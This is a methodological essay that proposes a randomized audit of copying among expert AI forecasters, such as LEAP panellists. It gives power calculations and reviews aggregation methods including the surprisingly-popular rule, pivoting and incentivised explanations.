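Survey organisers control what respondents see and when they see it, so they can measure copying as it happens, without waiting for outcomes. An audit could go as follows:

1. Respondents give a sealed first answer, meaning one that they submit before seeing anyone else's and cannot change. It records what they believed on arrival, including anything they had already borrowed.
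2. They name the forecasts, people and AI models they relied on, and say what they would have answered without them. Organisers can then see which respondents share a source.
3. They guess the median of the group's first answers, which shows what each of them takes the consensus to be.
4. The organisers show the true median to a randomly chosen half of the panel.
5. Everyone answers again. If the half that saw the median moves towards it more than the other half does, the difference is the median's influence.
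6. The same people answer the question in later waves, and the organisers record the date of every revision. They can then check whether the influence lasts and which revisions followed a piece of news.
7. Before the first wave, the organisers publish the tests they will run and the results they will count as copying, so that they cannot pick a convenient test afterwards.

LEAP would be a good place to try this. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, LEAP asks five or six questions a month, collects written reasons with each forecast, and planned from the start to begin repeating questions in its second year. The institute also lets panellists compare their forecasts with other people's when it reports results. An audit would have to withhold that comparison from everyone until all panellists had given a first answer, and from half the panel for longer.

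### Before anyone sees the median

Questions about sources should come after the respondent's first forecast, because naming a trusted forecaster can bring that forecaster's date to mind.

Analysts can check whether people who name the same main source give similar answers. Suppose the standard deviation is 25 percentage points across the whole panel, but 20 points among people who share a main source. Differences between the source groups then account for 36% of the variance (1 − 20²/25²). Copying would produce this pattern, but so would people choosing to read writers they already agree with. It also helps to ask where each source got its figure, in case two popular writers both took theirs from a third.

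Asking forecasters to guess the median before they see it helps separate learning from social pressure. Suppose Ann and Bob both answer 20%, and the median is 40%. Ann guessed 40%, while Bob guessed 20%. Bob learns something when he sees the median, so it is reasonable for him to move toward it. Ann already expected that median and could take it into account in her first answer. If she moves as far as Bob, she may be moving because she is uncomfortable standing apart. She may also have been unsure of her guess, so analysts would need to compare many people like Ann with many like Bob.

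### How small an effect the panel could detect

Suppose 300 panellists take part, 150 in each half, and their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. The simplest test compares the average second answers of the two halves. The standard error of the difference is

25 × √(1/150 + 1/150) ≈ 2.9 points

The true shift must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 8.1 points, for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

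The first answers make the test more sensitive. Much of the variation in second answers was already present in the first, and analysts can remove it by comparing people who gave the same first answer. If r is the correlation between first and second answers among people who are shown nothing, this adjustment multiplies the standard error by √(1 − r²).

| Correlation between first and second answers | Standard error (points) | Smallest detectable shift (points) |
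|---|---|---|
| First answers not used | 2.9 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.5 |

With a correlation of 0.8, using the first answers is worth as much as increasing the panel from 300 to about 830.

Comparing averages can miss copying completely, because forecasters who move up toward the displayed median can cancel out those who move down. Even if everyone moves 40% of the way to that median, the average shifts by eight points only if the median is 20 points from the original average.

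Analysts should therefore also run the revision test in each half, since it measures movement towards the median from both sides. Comparing the halves also removes the effect of noise, which was Clements's objection to the test. With a correlation of 0.8, noise alone gives a b of about 0.2 in the half that saw nothing. The difference in b between the halves has a standard error of about 0.07, so the panel could detect a difference of 0.19. That corresponds to an influence, w, of 0.24, so 300 people are enough to detect copying if seeing the median closes about a quarter of the gap that would otherwise have remained.

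A non-significant result would not show that the panellists forecast independently. The 95% confidence interval for w would be about ±0.17, so an estimate of zero would still be compatible with people closing a sixth of the gap. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 870 panellists, or several questions per person.

The organisers should fix two thresholds in advance. They could agree to report copying if the whole interval for w lies above zero, and to report negligible influence only if the whole interval lies below, say, 0.2. Any other result would count as undecided. They should also name one main question and one main test, because even if nobody copies, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

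### Second answers and later waves

Panellists should give their second answer in the same session as the first. If they answer later, news may arrive in between, the two halves of the panel may talk to each other, and people may drop out. The number of experts who completed LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, though by only 4% between the second and third. Losing 23% of a panel of 300 would raise the smallest detectable shift in the simplest test from 8.1 to 9.2 points. Dropout would do more harm if seeing the median made people more likely to leave, because the two halves would then no longer be comparable.

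A later wave of the survey can show whether the influence lasts. If the half that saw the median is still closer to it three months later, those people have probably adopted it. If the difference has gone, they may have returned to their own view, or the other half may have seen the median elsewhere. The organisers can make the second explanation less likely by publishing the result only after the later wave.

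To judge whether people moved too far, the organisers should include short-range questions in the audit and compare the errors of the two halves once the outcomes are known.

### When an answer is more popular than people expected

If the audit shows that panellists share much of their evidence, the plain average gives that evidence too much weight. Panellists' guesses about other people's answers can help correct this, even when no outcomes are known.

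For questions with a few fixed answers, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than respondents predicted. One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes because they knew it is a large and historic city, and they expected almost everyone to agree. The people who said no probably knew the capital is Harrisburg and expected to be in the minority. Yes therefore got fewer votes than predicted, and the rule correctly chose no.

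Suppose 65% of a panel say an AI milestone will arrive by 2035, but panellists on average expected 80% to say so. "No" gets 35% of the vote instead of the expected 20%, so the rule picks "no" even though most panellists said "yes".

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. Voting can fail because it counts shared knowledge once for every voter. In the artwork test, everyone knew that expensive works are rare, so each voter leaned towards a low price. A typical art professional recognised a $100,000 work as expensive 30% of the time, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time.

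The gains varied from 48% fewer errors on state capitals to 14% fewer on general knowledge. All these questions had answers that somebody could already know. Nobody knows the date of a future AI milestone, so the minority may just be mistaken. Prelec and colleagues warn that the rule finds the answer that best fits the available evidence, and that this evidence may be misleading. Someone who wants "yes" to win could also manipulate the rule by predicting that few people will answer "yes", which makes its actual share look surprisingly high. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people for accurate predictions and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.

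### Pivoting away from shared evidence

Most AI forecasts are dates or probabilities. Palley and Soll's *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* introduced a method for such numbers called pivoting. Respondents give their own best estimate and guess the average of everyone else's. Each respondent knows that the others share the common information but hasn't seen their private information. The guesses are therefore closer than the estimates to a forecast based only on the common information, and the analyst corrects the average estimate by moving it away from that forecast.

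The simplest version moves the average by the difference between the two figures:

minimal pivot = 2 × average estimate − average guess

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, doubles the correction:

neutral pivot = 3 × average estimate − 2 × average guess

Suppose the common information about a milestone points to 2047, and the private information of a large panel averages 2027. The correct date is also 2027. If everyone gives the two kinds of information equal weight, the average forecast is 2037. Panellists expect other people's private information to agree with their own best estimate, so their guesses of the panel's average forecast have a mean of 2042, halfway between 2047 and 2037. The minimal pivot is 2 × 2037 − 2042 = 2032, and the neutral pivot is 3 × 2037 − 2 × 2042 = 2027. The table repeats the calculation for other weights.

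| Weight on private information | Average forecast | Average guess | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2042 | 2045.8 | 2038.3 | 2034.5 |
| 50% | 2037 | 2042 | 2032 | 2027 |
| 80% | 2031 | 2034.2 | 2027.8 | 2024.6 |

In the last row the neutral pivot goes too far, but it is still closer to 2027 than the average forecast is. Rilling proves that doubling is the largest such correction that, whatever the weight, never does worse than the average in expectation. The proof assumes a large crowd whose answers follow the model, apart from random errors.

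Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* describes three experiments, one with controlled evidence and two in real-world contexts, in which the minimal pivot could significantly outperform the average. Rilling then compared several methods on data from 12 experiments. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for five of these methods. Errors on the basketball games are on a scale from 0 to 1.

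| Task | Average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Prices of groceries | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
| Bias of a coin, all judges with private evidence | 7.53 | 5.34 | 5.29 |
| Winners of basketball games, round of 16 | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.423 |
| Winners of basketball games, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

The neutral pivot beat the average in all 12 experiments and was the best of the seven methods in eight. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (Palley and Satopää, 2023) instead uses people's guesses about their peers to give each estimate its own weight. The neutral pivot had a smaller error than this method in ten of the 12 experiments. But for the basketball games, the only forecasts of future events, its error was just 1% to 3% smaller than the average's. It also did badly in crowds of about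 five, which rules it out for small expert groups.

Pivoting is risky if people misjudge one another for reasons unrelated to shared evidence. In the digital minds survey by Caviola and Saad, the AI experts' median answer was 50%, and their median guess of their colleagues' answers was 32%. With these medians, the minimal pivot gives 68% and the neutral pivot gives 86%. If the experts just misjudged their colleagues, the pivots wrongly add 18 or 36 percentage points.

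Pivoting can also give impossible results when probabilities are small. If a panel puts the chance of extinction at 3% on average and expects others to say 7%, the minimal pivot is −1%. Rilling replaces negative results with zero, but zero is not a sensible reading of that panel. In an online appendix, Palley and Soll report that the minimal pivot helped most when the right answer was near 50% and less when it was near 0% or 100%. Pivoting is therefore better suited to AI timelines than to extinction risk.

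The audit should come before the correction, because either pivot would push the average of a panel that exaggerates even further from the honest average. This is because pivoting has the same form as the formula for undoing herding, E = F + (F − C) × k / (1 − k). If the average guess is used as C, the minimal pivot undoes a k of 0.5 and the neutral pivot undoes a k of two thirds.

### Separating information from noise

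With enough resolved forecasts, analysts can also find out why the two halves of the panel differ in accuracy. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its model with forecasters who estimate the chance that two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. Someone with no information should say 25%. Someone who sees the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails, so her forecasts vary because she has information. If she sees an unrelated toss by mistake, her forecasts vary just as much, but the variation is all noise. Someone who wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased and always says 36%.

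In the model, information is the variation in forecasts that moves with the outcomes, and noise is the rest. Satopää and colleagues estimate both, along with bias, jointly for a treatment group and a control group. In the audit, the treatment group would be the people who saw the median. If their forecasts converged because noise fell, seeing the median helped them, but if information fell, they gave up evidence that would have improved the average.

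The model was built for yes-or-no questions and needs a lot of them. Satopää and colleagues applied it to a geopolitical forecasting tournament, using between 87 and 191 questions per comparison, and found that training, teamwork and selecting top forecasters all improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise. At five or six questions a month, LEAP would need well over a year just to ask 87 questions.

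The right way to combine forecasts also depends on how much the forecasters have talked to one another. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found this with data from the same tournament. Averaging works almost entirely by cancelling noise. A more elaborate method treats part of the disagreement as private information and moves the combined forecast further from 50%. It was the most successful statistical method for people who worked alone, but it did worse than a form of averaging for groups made up almost entirely of teammates, because teammates' remaining disagreements were mostly noise. If an audit finds strong mutual influence, that is therefore a reason to prefer a simpler average.

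### Paying people to explain their forecasts

Written explanations can show which evidence forecasters share. Suppose 30% of what each of ten experts knows is a single piece of evidence they all share, and the rest is private. Someone who sees only their forecasts can learn as much as they would from about 2.7 independent experts (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)). Someone who also reads their reasons can count the shared piece once and each private piece once, and so learn as much as from 7.3 independent experts (0.3 + 10 × 0.7). The gain is smaller if the experts' evidence overlaps in more complicated ways, because each additional expert then has less to add.

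*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to pay experts for good explanations, which take time to write. Experts report in turn to a supervisor, and each can read all the earlier reports. The supervisor updates a forecast after every report. Once the outcome is known, each expert earns money according to how much their report improved the supervisor's forecast. The supervisor promises in advance to ignore any forecast without an explanation, so an expert who gives only a number earns nothing. Repeating evidence already on record also earns nothing, because it does not change the supervisor's forecast.

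Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if everyone else is honest and the payment covers the effort, no expert can gain by misreporting a forecast or leaving out the explanation. The guarantee is weaker for the content of the explanation, because an expert could invent different reasons that lead to the same forecast and earn just as much. To discourage this, the researchers suggest also rewarding experts for the accuracy of the supervisor's later forecasts, since false reasons would make those forecasts worse.

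For questions without a timely outcome, such as extinction by 2100, Srinivasan and colleagues describe a version of their proposal that stops at a random point and scores everyone against the final forecast. This brings back some of the danger of reciprocal scoring, since experts gain by predicting what later experts will conclude. They expect later experts to expose misleading explanations, but nobody can check the final forecast against an actual outcome. They leave experiments to future work, so the proposal has a proof but has not been tested with real forecasters.

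A panel could start more simply by having judges mark which pieces of evidence each explanation uses, so that analysts could count how many panellists rely on each piece. LEAP already has human and AI judges who select the best explanations for prizes, using criteria that the institute keeps secret to prevent gaming. Participants wrote 1.7 million words of explanations in the first three waves, including over 600,000 by experts and superforecasters. If panellists exchange explanations, they should do so after the second answer, because an earlier exchange would interfere with the randomised comparison.

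### Objections to the audit

The audit cannot detect copying that took place before the survey. People who adopted the usual date years ago will not change their forecasts when they see it again, so a panel of them would have a low w, as a panel of independent thinkers might. The questions about sources help with this problem, and so would a question on which nobody has yet published a forecast, such as the top score on a new benchmark. If people who share a source agree closely about a famous milestone but not about the new benchmark, they probably copied the usual date for the milestone.

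Individuals usually forecast better when they can see other people's views, so the audit hides the median only for a while, as Estimize has done since its experiment with Da and Huang.

But giving a sealed answer first may change how people use the median. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked people to estimate calories with the help of others' opinions. Those who could form their own estimate first made poorer use of the opinions than those who could not. A panellist who has just committed to 20% may likewise stick to it, so the audit could understate how much people copy in ordinary life. The organisers could check this with a third group that sees the median before answering. With 100 people in each group and no first answers to adjust for, they could detect only differences of about ten points or more.

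Respondents may not know their own sources, since someone who heard a date on a podcast can remember the date but forget the podcast. The randomised display does not depend on memory, and it can also be used to check what people say about themselves. If panellists who claim to ignore the consensus move towards it as much as everyone else, analysts should put little trust in their lists of sources either.

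People who join a panel differ from those who decline. In LEAP's first wave, 28% of respondents had ties to the effective altruism movement, compared with 14% of everyone invited. Only 8% of respondents worked at a top AI company, compared with 18% of everyone invited. When the institute gave more weight to under-represented groups, its main results barely changed. That is reassuring about the average forecast, but it is weak evidence about copying, because the people who declined might defer more, or less, than similar people who took part.

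LEAP also invited 172 people whom other invitees had recommended, so the organisers should record who recommended whom and repeat the analysis without the recommended members. They could also run the randomised step in a large one-off survey of published researchers. With 1,700 respondents, even a simple comparison of averages could detect a shift of 3.4 points, and the result would not depend on who is willing to answer questions every month.
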